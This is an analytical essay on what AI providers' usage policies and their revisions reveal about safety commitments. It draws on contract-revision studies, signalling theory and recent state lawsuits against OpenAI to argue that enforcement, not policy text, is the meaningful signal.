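# What AI usage policies and their revisions reveal about provider safety commitments

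## What a usage policy is and what it could show

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is the rules an AI provider publishes on what people may not do with its models. Prohibited uses range from building biological weapons to sending spam, and a user who breaks the rules can lose access to the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had such rules since at least February 2021. The earliest entry in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026) dates from that month and concerns a ban on tweet generators. Other developers followed. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models.

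Providers revise these rules often. A revision is a new published version with its own effective date, and a changelog is the provider's short description of what changed. A material change alters what the provider allows, requires or enforces. For example, OpenAI logged in November 2022 that developers no longer had to register their applications and that it would monitor for violations instead. Edits to layout or wording alone are not material, such as the "small copy and ordering edits" that OpenAI logged in March 2021 alongside some new requirements. Outsiders look to revisions for clues about how seriously a company takes safety, largely because the policy text is public and most of what the company does internally is not.

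### The rules and whom they bind

Legally, a usage policy is part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual users of its Claude models, include the policy outright. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate it by reference, so a business that accepts the terms also accepts the policy. OpenAI's *Education terms* do the same for teachers. Lawyers call this a standard-form contract, which one side writes and offers to everyone on the same terms. Its stock wording is called boilerplate. Users can accept or reject the contract but not negotiate it. Anthropic may revise the consumer terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using Claude after a revision has agreed to it.

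The rules also apply to people who have no direct dealings with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use the Claude app, developers who connect their software to Claude through its API (the interface for sending requests to the model), companies that buy access through a cloud provider, and the end users of whatever those companies build. A bank with a Claude-based chatbot has to make sure its customers follow Anthropic's rules.

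The same terms don't apply to everyone, so for some customers the public text is not the full set of rules. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with government customers that tailor the restrictions to their public mission. OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirmed that express permissions in existing agreements still apply.

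The version Anthropic put into effect on 12 November 2026 has three parts. The universal prohibitions apply to every user and purpose. Their fifteen headings cover weapons, attacks on computer systems, the sexual exploitation of children, surveillance, fraud and sexually explicit content, among other subjects.

The next part permits high-risk uses on conditions. If a company uses Claude to recommend whether to grant a mortgage or reject a job applicant, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it first, and the company must make clear to the applicant that AI played a part. Anthropic lists eleven such areas, from medicine to immigration status. For hardware that can hurt people, the policy also requires that a qualified person be able to stop the machine at any time and that limits such as those on speed or force not depend on the model's output. A provider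 can tighten a rule by adding a condition without forbidding anything new, so anyone who compares policies only by counting bans would miss the change.

Last come additional guidelines for particular products. A consumer chatbot, for example, must disclose that it is an AI.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The earlier wording set a higher threshold. *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, a page on the terms-of-service tracker ConductAtlas, quotes it as "If we learn that you have violated". The policy does not specify which sanctions apply to which violations. In November 2026 Anthropic added a rule against sustained cruelty toward its models. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reported that the main way of enforcing it is Claude's ability to end the conversation. The policy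 does not list that measure among its sanctions.

### Documents that resemble a usage policy

A provider can enforce a usage policy because it keeps control of the model. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement grants business customers a "non-exclusive right to access and use the Services". The model stays on computers that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can cut the customer off. A developer that releases its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can write the same prohibitions into a licence, but users who download the model can run it on their own machines. The developer then sees no requests and has no account to suspend, though it can sue if it learns of a violation.

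A safety framework is a provider's published plan for testing and limiting its own most capable models, so it binds the provider instead of the user. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matches safeguards to the risks of each model by setting capability thresholds. Anthropic added one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards. A safety commitment is a provider's promise about its own conduct, such as testing a model before release. Usage policies contain few of these. Anthropic promises in its usage policy to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and OpenAI promises in its own to hear appeals, but nearly every rule in both documents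 applies to the customer.

Providers also publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These descriptions guide training, so they affect when a model refuses all or part of a request. Refusals don't match the usage policy exactly, since a model may refuse to write a harmless scene for a novelist but agree to draft spam, which the policy prohibits. Anthropic also runs real-time safeguards that block some outputs, but it cautions that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy. The policy and the model's behaviour still have some common origin because, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, a single team designs the usage policy, influences model training, tests for harmful outputs and enforces the rules.

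### From written rule to outcome

Enforcement is whatever a provider does about prohibited use: refusing or blocking outputs, warning users, limiting, suspending or banning accounts, and reporting people to the authorities. Enforcement against an account has five parts, in order: the policy text, detection, a decision, a sanction and an appeal.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes enforcement from detection to appeal. Automated systems look for violations using classifiers, which sort content into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Users and outsiders can also send in reports. Staff may review what the systems flag. OpenAI weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's record when choosing a sanction, which may be a warning, a limit on sharing, or the loss of the account.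 The user can then appeal. An appeal overturn occurs when the provider reverses a ban that the user has contested.

Rules against spam show how much can go wrong in applying a policy even when its wording doesn't change. Anthropic forbids its users to "promote or facilitate the generation or distribution of spam", and OpenAI lists spam beside fraud, scams and impersonation. Neither company defines the word. Suppose a small firm asks a model for a sales email about office chairs and sends it to 20,000 strangers. Whether that counts as spam depends on how the provider's staff interpret the word, and they can change their interpretation without publishing anything.

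Detection is even harder, because the provider sees a request for a polite email, like many legitimate ones, and the mailing happens in other software. If the firm reaches the model through another company's product, the provider may be unable to tell end users apart. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* therefore advises developers to store an ID with each request and to consider assigning IDs to users, which leaves part of the detection to the customer. Access through a cloud provider has at times hidden even more. Under its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received data such as the volume of a customer's usage, but not the content. High volume might indicate a spammer, but a company that sends invoices also has high volume.

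The provider then decides whether to act on a flagged account by applying a threshold or having a person review it. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic page, describes automated actions that depend on continually refined thresholds, with human review for edge cases. Anthropic explains on its help page about appeals that warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the customer's whole account. One spammer among a large customer's many users may therefore never push the account over the threshold. If the provider raised the threshold, more spammers would get through, and nobody outside the company would know.

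Even a correct decision may achieve little. A warning leaves the chair seller free to continue. A ban does more, but only if the seller stays off the service. Anthropic forbids banned users to return through another account, but it has to detect them to enforce that rule. If the spammer is an end user of another business, OpenAI may ask that business to suspend the account, and may step in itself if the business is slow. Appeals can leave a wrong decision in place or reverse a correct one. A charity whose newsletter looked like spam may never appeal, or may wait a long time for an answer (Anthropic's help page carries a notice that replies are slower than normal), while a spammer with a plausible story may get the account back.

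A provider does not lose a rule by leaving it unenforced. Anthropic reserves the right, in both its consumer and commercial terms, to enforce later what it has not enforced so far, so a prohibition can stay in the text for years without being enforced.

Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Say that users run 1,000 spam campaigns with a model. Detection flags 30% of them, reviewers confirm 80% of the flagged cases, and 75% of the confirmed cases end in a sanction. Then

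1,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 180

campaigns meet with a sanction and 820 do not. Those 820 are the enforcement gap, the difference between what the policy text prohibits and what the provider detects and acts on. With a better classifier that flags 60%, sanctions double to 360. The policy has not changed by a word.

### What the evidence has to answer

If revisions track enforcement, a change in wording should go with a change in what the provider detects, decides or punishes, though the change in enforcement may come first. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the November changes as clarifications of existing rules and says that the company drew on misuse observed over the past year. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, relays Anthropic's assurance that most of the changes mirror what it already enforced. If that is right, the text followed the practice,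 and a search for tougher enforcement that began at 12 November would start too late.

The text of a usage policy is, by itself, a weak signal of safety posture, meaning how much a provider does and gives up to prevent harm. A credible signal is a statement or act that a provider without the commitment would lose too much by imitating. Adding a prohibition to a policy costs almost nothing, so hiring reviewers and turning away paying customers are more credible signals because both cost the provider money.

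The size of the enforcement gap for a given rule is hard to measure. In the spam example, the provider can count the 180 sanctions, but neither it nor anyone else can count the 1,000 campaigns, because there is no record of the ones it failed to detect. A doubling of bans could therefore mean better detection or twice as much spam.

A provider's safety depends on what it does and what results, so a stricter usage policy is not enough to show that a provider is safer. Providers also have reasons to write strict rules that have little to do with preventing harm. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer must defend the company against third-party claims over use that violates the usage policy, so a longer list of prohibitions moves more legal risk onto customers whether or not anyone looks for violations. Klyman found that developers also use these policies to keep competitors away from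 their models. OpenAI's ban on training substitute models with its outputs may have both commercial and safety motives. It plainly protects OpenAI's business, but OpenAI also says that capabilities can pass to the new model without the safeguards.

Some strict rules could make a provider less safe. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to produce harmful output by working around its safeguards) without prior authorization. Strict enforcement of such rules would keep out some of the people who find flaws, and Klyman warned that it can hinder researchers. Conversely, an apparent loosening may make a provider safer. Anthropic lets security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards, and a provider that vets such users may control the risk better than one that bans these uses but never checks for compliance.

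The text still gives the provider a contractual basis for suspending people, and it influences customers who read it. Cornelißen points out that a client or an in-house legal department can now hold a product team to whatever the policy makes explicit. A careful company may change its product for that reason alone, without the provider detecting anything, though the chair seller probably won't.

Each kind of evidence covers only part of the chain. Studies of other standard-form contracts, comparisons of providers' rules and archives of old versions all concern the text. Providers' enforcement figures cover sanctions and sometimes appeals, and they give some information about detection when a company reports how many cases its systems flagged. Outside testers can measure refusals and blocks, and if they keep an account running long enough, they can also see whether the provider acts against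 it. Case reports sometimes reveal the decision itself, including exceptions the provider made, but only for cases that became public. Scorecards of safety commitments assess the provider's own conduct, which is outside the chain, so they are mainly evidence about safety posture. Outsiders see the least of detection, which heavily affects the size of the enforcement gap.

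## What studies of standard-form contracts found about change

Researchers have studied other standard-form contracts for decades, and some have measured how often companies revise their terms and what factors are associated with those revisions. A usage policy is part of such a contract, so these studies give a rough idea of what to expect when an AI provider revises one.

### Software licences from 2003 to 2010

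The closest precedent comes from consumer software. In *Set in Stone?* (2013), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor compared the end-user licences (the contracts buyers accept in order to use a program) of 264 software companies in 2003 with the licences the same companies used in 2010. The companies sold in 114 markets. Most were small, and half had revenues of $1.7 million or less in 2003.

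Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor checked each licence for 32 common terms, on matters such as warranties, damages, transfer to another user and data collection. They compared these terms with the default rules in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American model law on sales, which apply to anything a contract doesn't cover. Each term that favours the seller more than the default, such as a ban on reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works), adds a point to the licence's pro-seller score, and each term that favours the buyer more, such as an express warranty, subtracts one.

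Over the seven years, 103 companies, or 39%, materially changed at least one term. Most of these changed only one or two, though some changed as many as fourteen. *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, reused the sample and reported the results term by term. The average score rose by 0.58 points across the sample. Since only 39% of the licences changed, those that did moved about 1.5 points toward the seller on average.

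The average licence also grew, from 1,517 words to 1,938. Licences with a material change grew by a median of 435 words and the rest by a median of one word, so added length was a fair sign of a material change. The average licence remained about as readable as a scientific journal article.

Four of the 32 terms restrict what the buyer may do with the program, so they are the most similar to the rules in a usage policy. All four became more common. Bans on reverse engineering rose from 66.3% of licences to 71.6%, bans on modifying the program from 59.8% to 64.0%, and restrictions on derivative works from 35.2% to 37.9%. Limits on the purpose of use, such as "internal purposes only", rose from 18.2% to 22.7%. These figures do not cover whether any seller took action against buyers who broke the terms.

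Younger, larger and growing companies, and those with in-house lawyers, were more likely to change existing terms and add new ones. Terms became more common if courts enforced them more often over the period, and rarer if courts enforced them less often. That fits with companies watching what happens to a term and adjusting, but it is a correlation across terms, and the lawyers who follow court rulings also follow their competitors.

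The study also compares contracts from only two dates. A company that dropped a warranty in 2004 and restored it in 2008 therefore counts as unchanged, and the data don't show whether a lasting change came before or after the event that might explain it. A series of dated versions, like those in archives of AI policies, would reduce both problems.

### Learning from experience

Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler used the same licences to study why companies revise some terms and leave others alone. They argue that a company can revise a term sensibly only if it learns what the term costs, and that it can learn the cost of some terms only if it made a particular choice at the start.

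Their example is a warranty. A company that offers one can charge more for the product, but it doesn't know in advance how many buyers will make claims. If it offers the warranty, it learns the cost from the claims and can then decide whether to keep it. If it disclaims the warranty from the start, it never learns what the claims would have cost, so it has no new reason to reconsider. The disclaimer may stay in the contract for years even if the claims would have been cheap.

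Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the warranty is worth $10 to each buyer, and that claims will cost the company either $5 or $15 per copy. The company thinks there is a 40% chance of the low cost. Its expected cost is then

0.4 × $5 + 0.6 × $15 = $11

per copy, so it expects to lose $1 by offering the warranty in the first period. But afterwards it will know the true cost. With a 40% chance it keeps the warranty and earns $5 per copy in the second period, and otherwise it drops the warranty and earns nothing. That is worth $2 on average, which more than covers the expected loss. The company should offer the warranty partly as an experiment, and there is a 60% chance that it will then revise its contract.

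In general, write v for the warranty's value to the buyer, L for the low cost, H for the high cost and p for the chance that the cost is low. A company that cannot learn should offer the warranty only if

p > (H − v) / (H − L).

If offering it also reveals the cost, the threshold falls to

p > (H − v) / (H − L + v − L).

With the numbers above, the threshold falls from one half to one third. Companies therefore choose the informative option more often than its immediate payoff justifies, and later reverse some of those choices. This calculation sets the full model's term for the pull of the legal default to zero.

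Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler call a term like the warranty asymmetric, because only one version of it teaches the company anything. They call that version the learning mode. For a symmetric term, the company learns equally much or equally little whichever version it picks. A clause on collecting personal data is one example, since a seller that collects data finds out what the data are worth, and a seller that doesn't finds out whether it is falling behind competitors or pleasing its customers. If the hypothesis is right, the starting choice should predict revision for asymmetric terms and make no difference for symmetric ones. That is what they found:

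| Term and its version in 2003 | Changed by 2010 |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric, learning mode | 7.2% |
| Asymmetric, non-learning mode | 3.4% |
| Symmetric, legal default | 5.2% |
| Symmetric, departure from the default | 5.2% |

The gap of about four percentage points remained in comparisons of terms within the same contract, so it doesn't come from a few companies that rewrote everything. The published article, *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts: Theory and Evidence* (2022), reports the same pattern and adds supporting interviews with in-house lawyers.

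The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Nobody observed the companies learning. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler had no data on warranty claims and inferred the opportunity to learn from the type of term. They concede that readers could classify some terms differently, and the draft's counts of terms in each group don't all agree. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that sellers were just trimming generous terms, which would produce a similar result because the learning mode favours the buyer in most of the asymmetric terms. The regressions control for whether a term began at the legal default but not for whether it favoured the buyer.

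The effect is also small compared with everything else that determines which terms change. Even in learning mode, about 93% of terms were unchanged seven years later. In an Oxford law blog summary of *Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, Marotta-Wurgler and Dari-Mattiacci write that stickiness, a term's resistance to change, "is the result of an inability to learn". Research on corporate and government bonds suggests that an inability to learn is only one cause.

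### Terms that outlive their purpose

A company may know that a term is poor and still keep it because everyone else uses it. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, divide the advantages of a common term into two kinds. Learning benefits come from past use: courts have already interpreted the wording, earlier drafters have found the mistakes, and investors recognise it. Network benefits come from future use, because courts will go on interpreting the term and lawyers will go on advising about it for as long as many companies have it in their contracts. (Learning here means what a company gains from others' experience, whereas the warranty example concerns its own.)

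These benefits can keep a bad term in place, whether it became obsolete when business conditions changed or was poor from the start and spread anyway. Some companies also adopt a term that suits most others but not them. Clients judge a lawyer largely by how contracts turn out, so a cautious lawyer may, out of self-interest, prefer familiar wording with predictable results even when a customised clause would serve the client better.

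Kahan and Klausner raised the argument about lawyers as a possibility to investigate and made no claim about how common the problem is. They had more evidence on shared wording. In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997), they traced clauses from the late 1980s that protect bondholders against events such as a debt-financed takeover. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network benefits and for switching costs, and found that the banks underwriting the bonds significantly influenced which clauses companies chose.

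The best-known case of a sticky term is the pari passu clause in government bonds, which is meant to make a debtor's creditors rank equally. In 2000, in a case brought by the investment fund Elliott Associates, a Brussels court interpreted the clause in a new way that alarmed people working in sovereign debt. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (Adams, 2014) reports that in a large majority of later deals, lawyers made no attempt to revise the clause, although standard theory predicts that they would rewrite it after such a ruling.

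For *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott interviewed the lawyers involved and built a database of government bonds going back to the nineteenth century. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, most of the lawyers could not coherently explain where the clause came from or what it was for. The book's title comes from a remark about a law firm's software, which let a junior lawyer produce a bond contract in three and a half minutes. Gulati and Scott attribute the clause's survival mainly to the large law firms that dominate the market. In the few cases where lawyers did respond, they often added a new term without changing the faulty one.

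Such contracts do change, but often in response to outside events. In *Revising Boilerplate*, Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019) studied a clause that shields people such as shareholders from claims on a company's debts. In what they call preliminary work, they found that widespread revision depended on industry-wide events that signalled to each lawyer that others were about to revise too.

The bond research is in tension with the finding that software licences followed court outcomes. *The Form Knows Best*, by Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, drew on more than 170 interviews with senior deal lawyers and concluded that they rarely consult case law and mostly inherit their forms. One likely reason for the difference is who drafts the contract. An outside law firm hands it over and moves on to the next deal, while an in-house lawyer at a software company hears about the complaints. AI providers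 are more like the software companies in this respect, and at Anthropic the team that writes the usage policy also enforces it.

### How few buyers read the terms

Economists have argued that a minority of customers who read the terms carefully can push companies to improve them, because a seller that can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone terms good enough to keep the readers. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether that minority exists by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

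A well-known numerical example of the argument that informed buyers keep sellers' terms fair assumes that a third of buyers are informed, more than a hundred times the share found to read licences. In a 2009 version of their study, with 66 companies, Bakos and colleagues estimated that a seller would do better to lose every buyer who reads the licence than to add a term giving buyers free maintenance and support. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that more prominent links had little effect on readership, and that people who read a licence were equally likely to buy whether or not it was one-sided.

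Ordinary chatbot users probably give usage policies no more attention than software buyers give license agreements, so a provider is unlikely to lose many of them over a policy's wording. Companies that build on a model have more reason to read the policy, since they could lose access for violating it. Journalists and officials read it as well, and a provider's concern for its reputation may keep its terms in check where informed buyers don't. Bakos and colleagues left open the possibility that reputation has this effect on software sellers too.

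### What to expect of usage policies

If the learning hypothesis carries over to AI usage policies, providers change their enforcement first and the text later. Suppose the rule against spam still doesn't define the word, and in March a provider improves its detection and starts to catch many bulk mailers. Reviewers disagree about where sales outreach ends and spam begins, and users who appeal their bans raise cases nobody had considered. In September the provider adds a definition. Anyone who compares bans before and after September will see little difference and may dismiss the revision as cosmetic, although it reflects what the provider learned from six months of enforcement.

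The test is therefore whether cases rose before the revision in the area the provider revised and not in others. If a new law or a public scandal prompted the change, enforcement would be more likely to rise afterwards. Anthropic said its November 2026 changes drew on misuse it had observed, which fits the first pattern, but this is the company's own account.

Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler classify the clause on reverse engineering as asymmetric because a seller can learn how much harm the practice does only by allowing it. An AI provider that bans a use of its model can still learn from violations if it monitors for them. Otherwise, it learns about that use only from complaints and the news. This suggests that providers will revise rules more often in the areas they monitor.

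The reverse inference, that a rule whose wording hasn't changed for years is not enforced, is less safe. The rule may instead be so clear that reviewers never disagree about it. Providers have strong reasons to enforce their bans on child sexual abuse material, for example, and can do so for years without changing the wording.

The bond research also suggests that providers may add new rules more readily than they repair or delete old ones, so a policy may grow longer without necessarily becoming stricter in practice. It further suggests that if several providers reword the same rule within a few weeks, an outside event is a more likely cause than each company's own experience with enforcement.

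The licence study, though, gives reason to expect frequent revisions from AI providers whatever their attitude to safety. The companies that changed their licences most readily were young, large or growing, or had their own lawyers, and the leading AI companies have nearly all of these traits. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence about safety unless it is compared with how often such companies would have revised their policies anyway.

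### Where the comparison weakens

Most terms in a software licence set out who pays when something goes wrong. The seller learns from offering a generous warranty because it bears the cost directly. Usage policies also describe misuse, and much of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the contract. If someone uses a model to defraud a pensioner, the provider may never find out. The pro-seller score also has no clear equivalent for usage policies, because a stricter rule against fraud mainly protects third parties and there is no legal default to measure it against.

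Revision is also easier for an AI provider. In the warranty model, a revised contract applies only to later sales, and in 2010 only 10.6% of the software licences included a statement that their terms could change. Anthropic's revisions, however, bind everyone who keeps using Claude. AI providers will therefore probably revise their terms more often than software sellers did, and over smaller matters.

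A provider can also act on what it learns without changing its policy. The company in the warranty example has to change its contract to stop paying claims, but a provider that finds it is missing spammers can retrain a classifier or lower the threshold for a ban. A lack of revisions is therefore weak evidence that a provider has learned nothing, and policy text should track enforcement less closely than warranties track claims.

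Another problem is that the 30 developers whose policies Klyman examined are too few to separate the effects of size, age and legal advice, whereas Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor could compare 264 companies. It makes more sense to compare rules within one provider's policy, as Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler did with terms within the same licence. Providers also have few court rulings to react to, because there has been little litigation over usage policies. They are more likely to respond to regulators, the press and one another, none of which the warranty model includes.

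## When a published rule is evidence of commitment

A strict usage policy is evidence of commitment only if a provider without the commitment would be less likely to publish it. Two classic economics papers explain when that condition holds. One covers messages that take no money or effort to send, which economists call cheap talk, and the other covers signals that take substantial money or effort to send.

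### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. The sender wants a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose with full information. They showed that messages can still carry information, but less as the two sides' interests diverge.

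Their numerical example can be adapted to AI providers. Suppose a provider's safety posture lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Readers want to trust the provider as much as it deserves, and the provider wants to be trusted by 0.1 more than that. It can't credibly report an exact figure, because a provider at 0.5 would claim 0.6. At most, it can credibly convey which of two ranges it falls in. Providers below 0.3 call themselves lenient, and the rest call themselves strict. Readers then trust the first group at 0.15 and the second at 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A provider at exactly 0.3 would like to be trusted at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no provider gains by switching labels. If providers want 0.25 or more of extra trust, readers learn nothing from the message.

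A provider that wants as much trust as possible, whatever its posture, is in that last situation. But some providers gain from looking lenient. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman points out that a developer seeking commercial customers may go without a usage policy, because the customers' cautious lawyers could recommend a model without restrictions. A provider that publishes strict rules anyway risks losing those customers, so its rules provide a little evidence of commitment.

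Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) covers the case where a signal is expensive. In his example, employers can't tell workers who produce 2 from workers who produce 1. A unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the others 1, and it doesn't make either group more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 they would get without it. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can use it to identify them.

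In Spence's job-market model, education can signal productivity because it is harder for less productive workers to obtain. Publishing a usage policy costs every provider about the same, so publication alone doesn't show which providers are committed to safety. Enforcing a policy costs far more, but a provider that cares about preventing harm values the result, which offsets some of the expense. Enforcement could therefore distinguish committed providers from the rest, provided outsiders can see it.

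Klyman suggested that some companies may publish usage policies as a kind of public relations, since the policies cost them nothing if they don't invest in enforcement. He did not name a company that does this. He also observed that a long list of prohibitions may be less of a burden for developers who release their models' weights, since they often can't enforce it. These developers' policies did contain slightly more prohibitions on average, but he gave other possible reasons, including their reuse of standard licences.

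### Enforcement in court and by technical means

A provider can enforce a rule legally, by asking a court for damages or an injunction (an order to stop), or technically, by using its control of the model to refuse or block requests and suspend accounts. Legal enforcement is weaker. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that apart from some account suspensions, no developer had tried to enforce its terms, whether through monetary penalties or injunctions, despite regular violations.

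They think the developers had good reason not to try. A copyright licence needs something that copyright protects, and model outputs and weights are largely not copyrightable. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override state contract claims that would give a company copyright-like control over material that copyright doesn't protect. Federal laws against bypassing digital locks and against computer intrusion offer limited help. Bans on building competing models are probably even harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful uses.

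Henderson and Lemley see advantages in this. Enforceable terms would discourage good-faith research, restrict competition, and let companies create a form of ownership the law doesn't otherwise grant. The drawback is that developers have fewer tools against misuse, and Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They also warn policymakers against taking the terms at face value. When a US government agency asked about the risks of openly released models in 2024, Meta cited the prohibitions in its usage policy for Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download.

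A provider that runs its own model can close an account without going to court, so doubtful legal enforceability matters less. Technical enforcement also has limits, because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one. Developers that release weights can't rely on either legal or technical enforcement, so their prohibitions are the weakest evidence of commitment.

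The lack of lawsuits against users is weak evidence about a provider's commitment. A provider that cared a lot about preventing misuse would still have reason to avoid a case it expected to lose, especially if it could suspend the user the same day.

### When an empty promise has a price

Publishing a rule may expose a provider to penalties if it breaks the rule. Regulators can sue over deceptive claims, and journalists and customers can compare the text with what the company does. If those penalties are large enough, providers have a reason not to publish rules they don't intend to follow, so a published rule is more than cheap talk.

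Some invented figures show how large they have to be. Suppose a strict policy earns a provider $10 million in goodwill and costs $15 million to enforce. A committed provider values the harm it prevents at $8 million, and an uncommitted one values it at nothing. With enforcement, the committed provider gains 10 − 15 + 8 = $3 million and the uncommitted one loses $5 million. Without enforcement, each gains $10 million minus the expected penalty, which is the chance of exposure times the loss if exposed. With a loss of $100 million, the outcome depends on the chance of exposure:

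| Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Committed provider | Uncommitted provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | Publishes, does not enforce | Publishes, does not enforce |
| 8% | $8 million | Publishes and enforces | Publishes, does not enforce |
| 12% | $12 million | Publishes and enforces | Publishes nothing |

In the first row, even the committed provider leaves its rule unenforced, because it gains more by bluffing. In the second, the two providers behave differently but publish the same policy, so readers still can't tell them apart. The policy text is informative only in the third row. The example treats goodwill as fixed, but readers who suspected a bluff would give the provider less of it.

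American consumer law provides penalties of this kind and has no exemption for AI, as the privacy group EPIC stresses in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Florida's statute, for example, covers any representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. A company that knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive faces up to $10,000 per violation. A thousand violations would cost at most $10 million, which is little to a company the state values at more than $850 billion, but the state can also seek damages, repayment and court orders. Settlements can be much larger. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety.

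### What the states' lawsuits rely on

States have begun to use these laws against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

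According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states accuse the company of keeping up a façade of safety through, among other things, its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. Bernard and Hendrix don't mention the usage policy among their examples, but their list is not exhaustive, so one of the complaints may still quote it.

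The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) shows in more detail which company statements a state relies on. It never cites OpenAI's usage policy. Its claims of deception and misrepresentation rest on advertisements, on statements that safety is core to the company's mission, and on a post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida also cites OpenAI's promises about its own conduct. It alleges that the company pledged 20% of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI but delivered 1% to 2%, and that it gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation although its safety framework required extensive testing of high-risk systems. The complaint does discuss the terms of use, but as a take-it-or-leave-it contract that gives consumers no reasonable chance to understand the product. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

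A plausible legal reason for leaving the usage policy out is that a sentence such as "you may not use ChatGPT to plan violence" instructs the user and does not assert that ChatGPT will refuse to help or that OpenAI will notice. Florida also alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims, and reliance would be hard to argue for a document that few of them open. A provider therefore risks much more liability for deception over its marketing and safety commitments than over its prohibitions. The exceptions are the few clauses in which a provider promises to do something itself, such as OpenAI's promise to hear appeals.

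A prohibition may help a provider in a lawsuit, because it shifts responsibility to the user. Klyman thought this shift especially inappropriate when users at risk of self-harm turn to a model for help.

Liability can also make providers vaguer. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and added that no system can be perfect. A court would have trouble testing either statement. If specific promises attract lawsuits, a careful legal department may remove them, leaving outsiders with less to check.

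### How far a strict policy should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Say that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider is committed to safety. A committed provider publishes a strict usage policy with probability 0.9, and an uncommitted one does so with probability 0.75, because the text is cheap and looks good. After seeing a strict policy, the reader should believe in the commitment with probability

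(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.55.

After seeing the policy, the reader is about five percentage points more confident that the provider is committed. If the policy had been missing, the reader's confidence would have changed more, falling to about 29%, because few committed providers lack one.

Now the provider refuses a lucrative contract because the customer wants a use that the policy forbids. Committed providers do this with probability 0.6 and uncommitted ones with probability 0.1. The reader's belief rises to

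(0.545 × 0.6) / (0.545 × 0.6 + 0.455 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the refusal, which would have raised the belief to 86% without any policy. If the provider had accepted the contract, the belief would have fallen to about 35%.

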